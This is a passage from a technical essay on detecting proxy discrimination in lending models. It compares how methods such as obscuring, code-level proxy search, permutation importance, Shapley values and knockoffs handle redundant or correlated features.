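An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether and how group membership affects a lender's decisions. On this view, a list of the columns a model uses is useful only for describing how that happens. Columns x1 and x2 hold the same neighbourhood score, so the same applicants lose out under models A, B and C, and the auditor has little reason to care which column the lender's model uses.

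Redlining is a good example, as *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) points out. A lender that ignores race but uses postal code passes any test that changes only the race column. The auditor could scramble race and postal code together, but that would also destroy any information the postal code carries about repayment apart from race, and it would miss any other columns that carry part of the racial information.

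### Capacity and use

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover the protected attribute from a feature, from proxy use, which is how far that feature drives the model's output. An algorithm can probably predict skin colour from photographs of faces, so the photographs have proxy capacity for race, but a face recognition system doesn't necessarily use this capacity to anyone's disadvantage. In the lender's table, x1 has the same capacity whichever model the lender deploys, but model B doesn't use it.

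They also distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are several features that together reveal the attribute. Their example is a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex on its own, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man.

A small change to this example makes each feature completely uninformative on its own. Suppose a town has two single-sex schools, North for boys and South for girls. In 2000 the schools swap buildings, but the buildings keep their names. A lender has 400 applicants, 100 from each building before the swap and 100 from each after it.

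| | Graduated before 2000 | Graduated in 2000 or later | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 men | 100 women | 50% |
| South | 100 women | 100 men | 50% |
| Share of women | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who knows both the building and the period can always tell an applicant's sex, but knowing only one of them is no better than guessing. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, with sex as the outcome.

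Any measure that compares sex with one column at a time gives zero here. Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest training a model to predict the protected attribute from a set of features and using its accuracy as the measure of capacity. The model should be the same type as the deployed one, so that it can pick up any relationship the deployed one could. The auditor still has to choose which feature sets to test, and the more sets they test, the more will look like proxies by chance.

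### Obscuring the attribute in every other column

Adler and colleagues measure how much a model depends on a protected attribute by removing all trace of it from the other columns. The auditor needs a table that includes the attribute and a way to run the model on altered records, but doesn't need to see the model's code or retrain it. For a numerical column, the procedure works as follows.

1. Divide the applicants by group and rank them within their own group.
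2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give every applicant the new value for their rank.

Afterwards the column has the same distribution in every group, so its values no longer indicate which group a person belongs to. The procedure changes the values as little as possible to achieve this. The auditor does the same for the other columns, runs the unchanged model on the altered data, and records how much accuracy it loses. If the model is inaccurate to begin with, the auditor can instead count how many of its decisions change.

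Suppose the lender has six applicants and approves anyone whose model output is at least 5.

| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood scores | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Decisions | reject, reject, reject | approve, approve, approve |
| Obscured scores | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Decisions on the obscured scores | reject, approve, approve | reject, approve, approve |

Three of the six decisions change. The result is the same for models A, B and C, because x1 and x2 both move to the new values and stay equal. It is also the same for the model 101·x1 − 100·x2, which broke the range in the previous section. Obscuring one attribute in all the columns at once never creates a record in which the two copies differ.

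The procedure can remove any feature, not just a protected one. Adler and colleagues tested it on 6,000 artificial records in which three columns carried the same information: the row number, twice the row number, and the negative of the row number. A decision tree trained on these records used only the first column, and an older method that scrambles columns directly detected influence only from that column. Using the procedure to remove any of the three cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%, which is close to guessing.

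They also tested the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Scrambling the sex or race column itself changed almost none of a decision tree's predictions. Obscuring sex in the other columns changed 13% of the predictions, and obscuring race changed 8%. Most of the information about sex and race therefore reached the predictions through other columns, such as marital status. In all, the experiments covered five datasets and three types of model, and each run took between 13 seconds and just over three hours.

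The procedure treats each column separately, so it can miss complex proxies, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it removes all influence. The two schools are the worst case because men and women are already spread equally over the two buildings and the two periods, so the procedure changes nothing. A model that used the two columns to approve only men would get an influence score of zero for sex. The score also doesn't identify which columns carry the information.

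### Changing the attribute and rebuilding the record

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways an attribute can affect a model. Its direct influence is the change in output when only the attribute's own column changes, which is zero if the lender has deleted that column. Its indirect influence comes through other columns.

To measure the indirect part, they train two neural networks. One encodes each record as the attribute plus a remainder that is independent of it, and the other rebuilds the record from these two. The auditor changes the attribute, keeps the remainder, rebuilds the record, and runs the lender's model on the result. For example, a member of the protected group with a score of 3, the middle of that group, might be rebuilt with a score of 7 in both x1 and x2. All three models would then change their decision from reject to approve.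 This gives the auditor a result for each applicant as well as an average.

The method can in principle handle the two schools. The remainder could be the building, which is independent of sex, and changing the sex would then change the period. But if the networks leave information about the group in the remainder, the audit will underestimate the group's influence.

### Searching the model's internal computations

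An auditor who can read a model's code can look for the part that computes the protected attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) treat a model as a program and examine each part of its calculation. A part counts as proxy use if its association with the attribute and its influence on the output each pass a threshold.

For the association between a part's result X and the attribute Z they use

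d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The value is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the part's result comes from another random record. This is Quantitative Input Influence applied to a part of the program instead of an input.

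The association has to hold in both directions because, with enough columns, an algorithm can predict almost any attribute from the whole table. Under a definition that required only this, nearly every model would count as using a proxy. A postal code may determine an applicant's race, but race doesn't determine the postal code, so the code as a whole is not a perfect proxy. The condition "lives in one of the black areas" can be a perfect proxy. If the bank uses the code only to tell suburbs from the city centre, and both races are equally common in each, there is no proxy use.

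Reading the code can reveal discrimination that doesn't show in the decisions. In a variant of one of their examples, a bank approves people in white areas if they seem keen on a loan, and people in black areas if they do not. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves half of each group, so the decision has no association with race. But the bank refuses every keen black applicant because of where they live. The condition on the area has an association of 1 with race. If the two groups are the same size, it also has an influence of 0.5, so the search flags it.

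### Why the definition depends on the code

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have four properties that all seem reasonable.

- A model that uses the protected attribute itself has proxy use.
- Replacing the attribute with a perfect calculation of it from other columns makes no difference.
- Adding or removing a column that the model ignores makes no difference.
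- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

The two schools show how these properties conflict. Suppose a model approves men who graduated before 2000 and women who graduated later. It uses sex, so it has proxy use by the first property. If the lender replaces the sex column with a calculation from building and period, the model still has proxy use by the second property. But it approves exactly the people who attended North, so the period has no effect, and by the third property the lender can drop it. The model then uses only the building, which is independent of sex, so by the fourth property it has no proxy use.

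Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by defining proxy use in terms of the program's text. A program that first works out each applicant's sex and then approves everyone from North counts as proxy use, while one that simply approves everyone from North does not, although the two make the same decision about every applicant. A lender could therefore rewrite its code to avoid a finding of proxy use, and Datta and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover lenders who try to evade it.

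### What the search found

The algorithm checks every expression in the program and reports each one that passes both thresholds, so it finds every part that meets the definition. However, the number of expressions can grow exponentially. The software handles linear models, decision trees, random forests and lists of rules, but a deep neural network would make the program too large.

Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data without the column for sex. The tree split first on relationship, a column whose values include "husband" and "wife", and the search flagged that split because it was associated with sex and influenced the tree's decisions.

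The other two cases are weaker evidence because the associations and the datasets are all small. In a Japanese dataset of 125 credit applicants, a tree trained without sex as an input had an association with sex of 0.005, while its first question, about joblessness, had one of 0.020. In the records of 118 firefighters from a US court case on promotion exams, the association with race was 0.044 for the whole promotion rule, 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. In both cases, part of the model was more closely associated with the attribute than the whole model was, as the theory allows.

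The search considers one expression at a time, so it can miss a proxy made up of many scattered expressions that each have a weak influence. The search does better than obscuring in the case of the two schools. If a tree splits on building and period and approves only men, neither input alone reveals anything about sex, but the whole tree is also an expression, and its association with sex is 1.

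### Complex proxies in linear regression

A linear model has no natural parts of this kind, because a sum can be split in any order. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore allow any fraction of any term. If the model is Ŷ = β1·X1 + … + βn·Xn, a component is

P = α1·β1·X1 + … + αn·βn·Xn, with every α between 0 and 1.

The association of P with the attribute Z is their squared correlation, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output:

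association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P)·Var(Z)), influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

A component may need only a fraction of a term, because columns can carry more information about the group together than separately. Suppose X2 is unrelated to the group Z, and X1 equals Z − X2, where Z and X2 have the same variance. X1 then has an association of 0.5 with Z and X2 has none, but their sum is Z itself. If the model gives X2 twice the weight of X1, a component that includes the whole X1 term must include half of the X2 term to recover Z exactly.

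There are infinitely many components, so Yeom and colleagues treat the search as a geometry problem. They represent each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance, and the angle between two arrows gives the correlation between the variables. The arrows for components with a strong enough association with Z all lie inside a cone around Z's arrow or inside that cone's mirror image. The task is to find the longest of these arrows.

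Finding the longest arrow is not a convex problem, so a solver may get stuck before it finds the answer. They therefore also solve a convex version, which replaces the length of P with an upper limit, the sum of the lengths of its terms. Standard software solves this version in under a second. If the upper limit is below the threshold, the model has no proxy use by their definition. If it is above, the auditor has to check whether there is a proxy.

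The researchers applied the method to two models related to policing. One was the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The researchers had no access to that model, so they fitted a linear one to its scores for 290,085 people. The linear model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores and had only weak proxies for race. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.05, the highest influence they found was 0.008, and among those with an association of at least 0.07, it was zero to four decimal places. The result is reassuring only if the remaining 20% of the variation isn't related to race.

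The second model predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from the 90 columns left after Yeom and colleagues removed those that measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the black and white shares of a community's population. The column most closely associated with it had an association of 0.73, while a component of 58 columns had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the columns one at a time would have underestimated how much racial information the model could combine. Another component had an influence of 14.5, which is possible because other terms in the model cancelled most of its variation.

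Squared correlation can miss a proxy if the lender turns the score into a decision. In the two-schools example, a score could give applicants one point for having attended North and one for having graduated in 2000 or later. Every man would have 1 point, and the women would have either 0 or 2. The average is 1 for both sexes, so the squared correlation between score and sex is zero. But a lender that approves everyone with at least 1 point would approve all the men and half of the women.

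### Regions of a feature that concentrate a group

A feature can reveal the group for only some people. Weerts and colleagues found this in the Adult data using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relationship feature and sex scored only 0.271. Yet of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands, 19,715 were men. The overall score is low because other values, such as "not in family", include many people of both sexes.

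Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that measures the most revealing part of a feature instead of averaging over all of it, using only the table and not the model. For a categorical feature, the test calculates the group's share of the people in each category. For a numerical feature, it first divides the records into equal parts, such as tenths. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T. Because the highest of many shares tends to be too high by chance, Sharma recommends comparing T with the lower end of a confidence interval.

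One threshold for all groups would be unfair to small ones. If π is the group's share of all records, Bayes' rule gives its share p within a region as

p / (1 − p) = B · π / (1 − π),

where B is how many times more common the region is among members of the group than among everyone else. If T were 0.95 for every group, a group that makes up half of the records would need a B of 19, but a group that makes up 3% would need about 614. Sharma therefore fixes B and calculates the threshold for each group. Multiplying out gives p·(1 − π) = Bπ·(1 − p), and solving for p gives

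T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

For B = 19 and π = 0.03, this is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37. The test flags a feature for this group if members make up at least 37% of some region of the feature's values, compared with 3% of the whole table.

On simulated data in which the group made up 20% of the records, T was 0.83. One yes-or-no feature was "yes" for only 1% of people, but about 85% of those people belonged to the group. Its mutual information with group membership was 0.012. Another feature rose smoothly with membership, but only 31% of people in its highest tenth belonged to the group. Its mutual information was slightly higher, at 0.014, so a ranking by mutual information would have put this less revealing feature first.

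The same thing happened in the Adult data. Asian-Pacific Islanders make up 3.1% of the records, so T is 0.38.

| Native country | Records | Share of Asian-Pacific Islanders | Mutual information | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43,832 | 1% | 0.035 | no |
| Philippines | 295 | 95% | 0.019 | yes |
| India | 151 | 82% | 0.007 | yes |
| Vietnam | 86 | 98% | 0.006 | yes |

Being born in the United States has the highest score because it applies to most people and is evidence against membership. The test also flagged work in private households as a proxy for being female. Of the 242 people with that occupation, 94% were women, but its mutual information with sex was only 0.004.

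Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. This matters most for the choice of B, which Sharma leaves to the lender, offering 19 only as an illustration. In Californian census data, a low level of education was 3.2 times as common in one racial group as among everyone else, so the test flags education if B is 3 but not if B is 19. Sharma suggests, among other options, using the values for already accepted features, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender that set B just above the value for credit scores would never have to question those scores.

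The size of the regions also matters. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the records, and a narrow range of scores holds 1% of the records, all from members of the group. If that range falls within one tenth of the column, and the rest of that tenth has the usual 3%, members make up only about 13% of the tenth, well below 37%. The test also covers only simple proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. In the two-schools example, every building and every period has exactly 50% women, so the test flags neither column.

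### Where the methods disagree about models A, B and C

The methods give different descriptions of the same lender, as the six applicants from the earlier example show. The results below assume that there are enough similar applicants for every test to work.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the table | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues | ability to run the model | half of the decisions change | the same | the same |
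| Marx and colleagues | ability to run the model | all the decisions change | the same | the same |
| Datta and colleagues | the code | flags "x1 is at least 5" | flags "x2 is at least 5" | flags "the average is at least 5" |
| Yeom and colleagues | the weights | x1 has influence 1 | x2 has influence 1 | x1 and x2 have influence 0.25 each, and 1 together |
| Sharma | nothing | flags x1 and x2 | flags x1 and x2 | flags x1 and x2 |

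The first two methods treat the models as equivalent, which is right if the question is how group membership affects applicants. Their figures differ in size because obscuring moves both groups to a midpoint, while rebuilding a record moves an applicant all the way to the other group's scores. An auditor therefore can't compare one method's figures with the other's.

The methods that inspect the model identify the column that currently carries the information. That helps explain a particular refusal, but for model A it leaves out x2, which the lender could switch to. Sharma's test would have flagged both columns. It would also have flagged them for a lender whose model used only income, so it can't support an accusation on its own.

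Supporters of this view also have to accept that some protected information reaches any sufficiently accurate model if repayment rates differ between groups. Datta and colleagues use their algorithm only to find candidate proxy uses, and leave people to judge whether each one is acceptable. An audit also covers only the attributes the auditor thought to test, and only if the auditor knows or can estimate who belongs to each group. An audit for race and sex would not reveal that another column stands in for disability.

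## Whether importance scores can reveal redundant inputs

Auditors often start by computing an importance score for every column. The views described so far differ on how to compute that score when two columns, x1 and x2, are correlated. If the analyst changes x1 and leaves x2 alone, the test record describes no real person. If the analyst changes x2 along with x1, the score can't show which of the two columns the model uses.

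### How copies dilute permutation importance

Suppose the outcome equals a feature X with mean 0 and variance 1, the table contains m exact copies of X, and the model predicts the average of the copies. Its error is zero. Now shuffle one copy, so that it takes the value X̃ from another record. That copy contributes X̃/m to the average instead of X/m, so the prediction is off by (X − X̃)/m. Because X and X̃ are independent, their difference has a variance of 2, and the permutation importance of the copy, measured in squared error, is

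E[(X − X̃)²] / m² = 2/m².

If the analyst shuffles all the copies together, so that each record gets all m values from one other record, the prediction is off by X − X̃ and the importance is 2.

| Copies | Score of each copy | Sum of those scores | Score of all copies shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 2 |

With ten copies, each copy scores 0.02 and the group scores 2. The copies' individual scores add up to only 0.2. If the outcome also depended slightly on an independent feature, with a weight of 0.2, that feature would score 0.08 and rank above every copy. The group scores 2 only if the analyst shuffles all ten copies in the same order. Shuffling each in a different order gives a score of 1.1.

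This follows from a general rule for linear models. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that a feature's score is twice its squared weight times its variance. The rule doesn't include the correlation between features, so the scores depend entirely on how training divided the weight between them. If the neighbourhood score has variance 1, x1 gets a score of 2 and x2 gets 0 in model A, while each gets 0.5 in model C.

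### Two kinds of Shapley value

A Shapley value depends on what the analyst assumes about the columns not yet revealed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two assumptions. For a set S of known columns, the expected output is either

- E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the interventional version, which draws the unknown columns without regard to the known ones, or
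- E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the conditional version, which draws them from records that match the known ones.

Suppose an applicant to model A has a 7 in both columns, where the average score is 5. The expected output is 5 when nothing is known and 7 once x1 is known. The two versions differ when only x2 is known. In the interventional version, x1 stays at its average, so the expected output is still 5. Revealing x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 gets the whole credit of 2. In the conditional version, an x2 of 7 implies an x1 of 7, so the expected output rises to 7. Whichever column is revealed first gets the whole credit of 2. Each column comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 1.

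| Model | Interventional credit for x1 and x2 | Conditional credit for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| B: x2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| C: (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Conditional values therefore can't distinguish the three models. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves that with m exact copies, each gets 1/m of the credit, whether or not the model uses that copy. (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to model predictions.) With ten copies, each keeps a tenth of the credit, so credit is diluted less than under shuffling, and the credits still add up to 2.

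They also work out the credit for an imperfect stand-in. If a model g uses only a feature B, and the table also contains an unused feature R, the conditional credit for R is

½ · (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)]).

Suppose R is the applicant's language, and speakers of one language have an average neighbourhood score of 3. Their language then gets a credit of ½ × (3 − 5) = −1, although language is not an input to model A. In another city with the same overall average of 5, speakers of that language might have an average neighbourhood score of 8, and the credit would be +1.5. Mohseni and colleagues count this change of sign as a failure because the model is the same in both cities, but it is useful to an auditor because it shows which applicants the model disadvantages in each city.

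Interventional values can also find copies that shuffling one column at a time misses. The earlier model approves anyone with at least two ones among three identical columns, and each column has a permutation importance of zero. But for an applicant with three ones, revealing a second copy raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Each copy comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

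### The case against crediting unused inputs

Janzing and colleagues reject conditional values on causal grounds, because these assign importance to inputs that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues show this in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because it correlates with the inputs. Including it among the scored features also lowered the values of the others.

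They then tested both kinds of value on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is nearly automatic, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount. The test also assumes that applicants can change one column at a time, but an applicant who moves house changes both x1 and x2.

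Conditional values did better in a third test. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, and it may keep the wrong one. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit over the whole group. Training with a different penalty, the elastic net, spreads the model's weight over correlated genes, so interventional values give them credit too. An auditor can't choose the penalty, though, because they have to assess the lender's existing model.

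Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. They also point out that a conditional value can expose reliance on a sensitive feature that the developers deliberately left out. An auditor could add group membership to the table as a column the model ignores and check whether it gets credit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

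### The case against impossible records

Hooker and Mentch raise the opposing complaint, which is about shuffling. An analyst who shuffles pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contain no one like these men, so the model's output for them depends on how its algorithm happens to extrapolate.

They demonstrated this with an outcome simulated from ten features with known weights, five of which had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them in order of weight. When two of the five features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked the features correctly.

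A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome was one feature plus noise, and a second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first but no effect of its own. Where there were many records, the forest's predictions followed the first feature. Almost no records had one feature high and the other low, and in those regions some trees relied on the first feature and others on the second. Shuffling a feature moves many test records into those regions, so the second feature looked more important than it was.

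For someone looking for redundant inputs, this is less of an error than it seems. Changing the second feature does change the forest's output for some inputs, so the forest uses it. But shuffling gives the wrong size for the effect. Ewald and colleagues calculate the score for the earlier model x1 − x2, where the two columns are identical and unrelated to the outcome. Shuffling x1 raises the squared error from 1 to 3, an importance of 2. That equals the score of ten perfect copies together and is 100 times the score of each copy alone.

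In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reject unrestricted shuffling altogether because it makes the model extrapolate. They propose a conditional form of model reliance instead. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, also helped develop the original model reliance, which uses unrestricted shuffling.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) traces part of the problem to shuffling itself, which breaks a feature's links with the other features as well as its link with the outcome. A positive score may therefore only mean that the feature correlates with other features. The paper proposes shuffling a feature only among records with similar values of the features it correlates with, using each tree's own split points to decide which records count as similar.

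They simulated 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with weights of the same sizes. Under ordinary shuffling, the correlated features scored far higher than their weights justified. Under conditional shuffling, the two with a weight of 5 scored about the same as their independent counterparts, while the scores of the other two fell but remained somewhat too high. Conditional shuffling had a modest effect on real data covering 310 protein fragments and 104 features, where a feature that correlated only with unimportant ones rose from 11th place to 7th.

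A feature with a weight of zero and a correlation of 0.9 with two strong features is the kind of proxy an auditor wants to find, but conditional permutation importance lowers its score. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) concludes that whether the higher scores correlated features get from ordinary permutation importance are a bias or a benefit depends on the application. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, added a threshold that lets the analyst move gradually between ordinary and conditional scores.

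A correlated feature can score higher than its own weight in the outcome's formula justifies and still score far lower than its group does, so these inflated scores are consistent with the dilution described above. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* reports both problems.

### Why conditional tests miss exact copies

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling, or retraining the model after leaving out or shuffling the feature. They show that in linear models all these scores depend on the part of a feature that the others can't predict. Conditional shuffling gives

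2 · β² · Var(Xj | X−j),

where β is the feature's weight, and leaving the feature out and retraining gives half as much. For two features with variance 1, weight 1 and correlation ρ, the unpredictable part has a variance of 1 − ρ².

| Correlation | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Leaving out and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
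| 1 (exact copies) | depends on how training divides the weight | 0 | 0 |

An exact copy scores zero however much the model relies on it.

Knockoffs provide a statistical test of the same conditional question. They resemble Boruta's shadow features, but a knockoff keeps the original column's relationships with the other columns, which Boruta's shuffling destroys.

1. For each feature Xj, construct an artificial column X̃j without using the outcome. Swapping Xj and X̃j must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
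2. Train a model on the originals and the knockoffs together, and let Wj be the original's importance minus its knockoff's.
3. If Xj adds nothing once the other features are known, Wj is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, for example 0.1, and select every feature with W ≥ t.

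On average, at most a share q of the selected features are false discoveries. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced a widely used version of the method and applied it to data on Crohn's disease. According to *Refining Genetic Discoveries of Group Knockoffs via A Feature-level Filter* (2024), the guarantee requires no assumption about how the outcome depends on the features. But the analyst must know or estimate how the features depend on one another.

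In the lender's table, a knockoff of x1 must relate to x2 exactly as x1 does, so it must equal x2 on every record. The knockoff is therefore a third copy with the same information as the original, and the method has no basis for selecting x1 or x2. Near-copies cause a similar problem. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) explains that an informative feature becomes hard to detect when it correlates strongly with an uninformative one.

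*Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on the use of knockoffs in genetics, accepts that knockoffs of nearly identical variables have no power. It attributes this to the "fundamental undecidability of the question" rather than the method. This is a fair defence if the aim is to find which of two genetic variants carries the signal. An auditor listing proxies doesn't have to choose between two nearly identical inputs, because both belong on the list.

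### Testing correlated features as a group

The simplest fix is to group the copies and test them together. Hooker and Mentch say that the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain. They also show that the joint score can't be calculated from the single-feature scores.

Leaving out a group of copies and retraining detects them only if the group includes every copy. Suppose there are ten copies and the auditor has found nine. Shuffling the nine together in the averaging model still gives a score of 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. Leaving out the nine and retraining gives a score of zero, because the new model uses the tenth copy instead. For the same reason, removing pairs and retraining can't find a set of three copies.

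Group knockoffs test a whole group of features G instead of a single feature. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of X_G given all the features outside G. The analyst first clusters the features, for example by their correlations, as in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020). The joint distribution of the features and their knockoffs then only has to stay the same when entire groups are swapped with their knockoffs. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023) explains that this looser requirement allows more freedom in constructing the knockoffs, which can give the test more power. If x1 and x2 are in one group, a group test on repayment can detect the neighbourhood information, but it can't identify which columns in the group carry it.

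*A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) returns to testing single features, but without making copies cancel each other out. It tests whether the outcome is independent of a feature given the features in all the other groups. Because the test doesn't condition on the rest of the feature's own group, x1 and x2 both count as informative, while a useless column placed in their group by mistake does not. Of the knockoff methods, this one comes closest to giving a complete list with a controlled error rate.

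The group methods all depend on finding the right groups. If x1 and x2 end up in different groups, each makes the other look redundant again. Correlation can miss even an exact relationship. For example, if a score is symmetric around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero. Correlation also can't group the two columns in the two-schools example, because they are uncorrelated.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

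*MinShap* takes the smallest of the contributions that a Shapley value averages. Its example is a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the outcome is X3 plus noise. X1 and each noise term have a variance of 1. A feature's contribution is the variance in the outcome that it explains beyond the features revealed before it. The method does not use the maximum shown in the last column.

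| Feature | Contributions in the six possible orders | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 2 |
| X3 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 11/6 | 1 | 3 |

The minimum is above zero only for X3, so X1 and X2 count as redundant. *MinShap* proves that a feature's minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined. The proof assumes that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Exclusive-or violates this assumption. Each coin flip adds nothing on its own, so both have a minimum of zero, although both are strongly relevant.

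For exact copies the minimum is also zero, so the method drops both x1 and x2. An auditor instead needs a score that is above zero if a feature is informative in at least one order. The maximum has this property, and so does the ordinary average, because with ideal predictions no contribution is negative. A positive Shapley value lets an auditor detect a redundant feature, although *MinShap* treats it as a shortcoming. In practice, small samples make the contributions noisy, so the auditor needs a way to tell a small positive average from zero.

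### Copies in malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues tested how much credit copies take in practice. They trained malware detectors on EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features extracted from Windows programs, using XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM. With LightGBM, they added one exact copy of each of 20 features. The originals' total credit fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. When they then added up to 100 copies per group of related features, the detectors' accuracy did not change.

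| Loss of credit by the original features | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Median | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| Pattern | steady, mostly between 40% and 50% | over 80% in some groups, while others briefly gained credit |

Mohseni and colleagues read these results as support for the rule that each of m copies gets 1/m of the credit. But under that rule, the loss should be close to 100% when one feature has many copies. They attribute the smaller loss to LightGBM putting few or no splits on additional copies, and XGBoost's uneven results to how it breaks ties between identical columns. Both explanations concern training, although the researchers describe the detectors as fixed. If the detectors were trained on tables that included the copies, the copies that received credit were probably inputs the detectors used. The experiment would then be evidence that training divides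 credit among the inputs a model uses, not that Shapley values give credit to inputs it doesn't use.

Ranking inputs by credit is a poor way to find every copy. With LightGBM, any copies beyond the first few may get almost no credit, and with XGBoost, which copy gets it may be close to arbitrary. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose that an explanation should stay consistent when the analyst merges redundant features, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and they say that SHAP fails this requirement. An auditor can use this failure by deleting a suspected proxy, retraining, and looking for columns whose credit rises. The rise is harder to see when there are many copies. If ten copies share the credit equally, deleting one raises each remaining copy's share only from 10% to about 11%.

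### Choosing a score

Dilution matters less if the auditor uses all the scores together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values of each decision. If the second model does better than chance, the groups' decisions have different explanations. Models A, B and C would all fail this test, however their Shapley values divide the credit between x1 and x2. A model based only on income would also fail if incomes differ between the groups.

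An auditor who needs the names of the columns can compute both kinds of Shapley value for the lender's model. Interventional credit identifies inputs the model uses, and a column with only conditional credit is a stand-in that a later model could use. Conditional values are harder to compute. Chen and colleagues' exact method for linear models assumes normally distributed features and works through every subset of the columns. It also must invert a covariance matrix, which is impossible when some columns are exact copies unless the analyst modifies the calculation.

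The table below shows what each method would find for model A with enough data. The retraining, knockoff and MinShap rows use repayment as the outcome, and the group rows assume x1 and x2 are in the same group.

| Method | Does it flag the used copy, x1? | Does it flag the unused copy, x2? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling one column | yes, but weakly if a model spreads its weight over many copies | no |
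| Interventional Shapley values | yes | no |
| Conditional Shapley values | yes, with half the credit | yes, with half the credit |
| Conditional shuffling | no | no |
| Leaving one column out and retraining | no | no |
| Knockoffs for single features | no | no |
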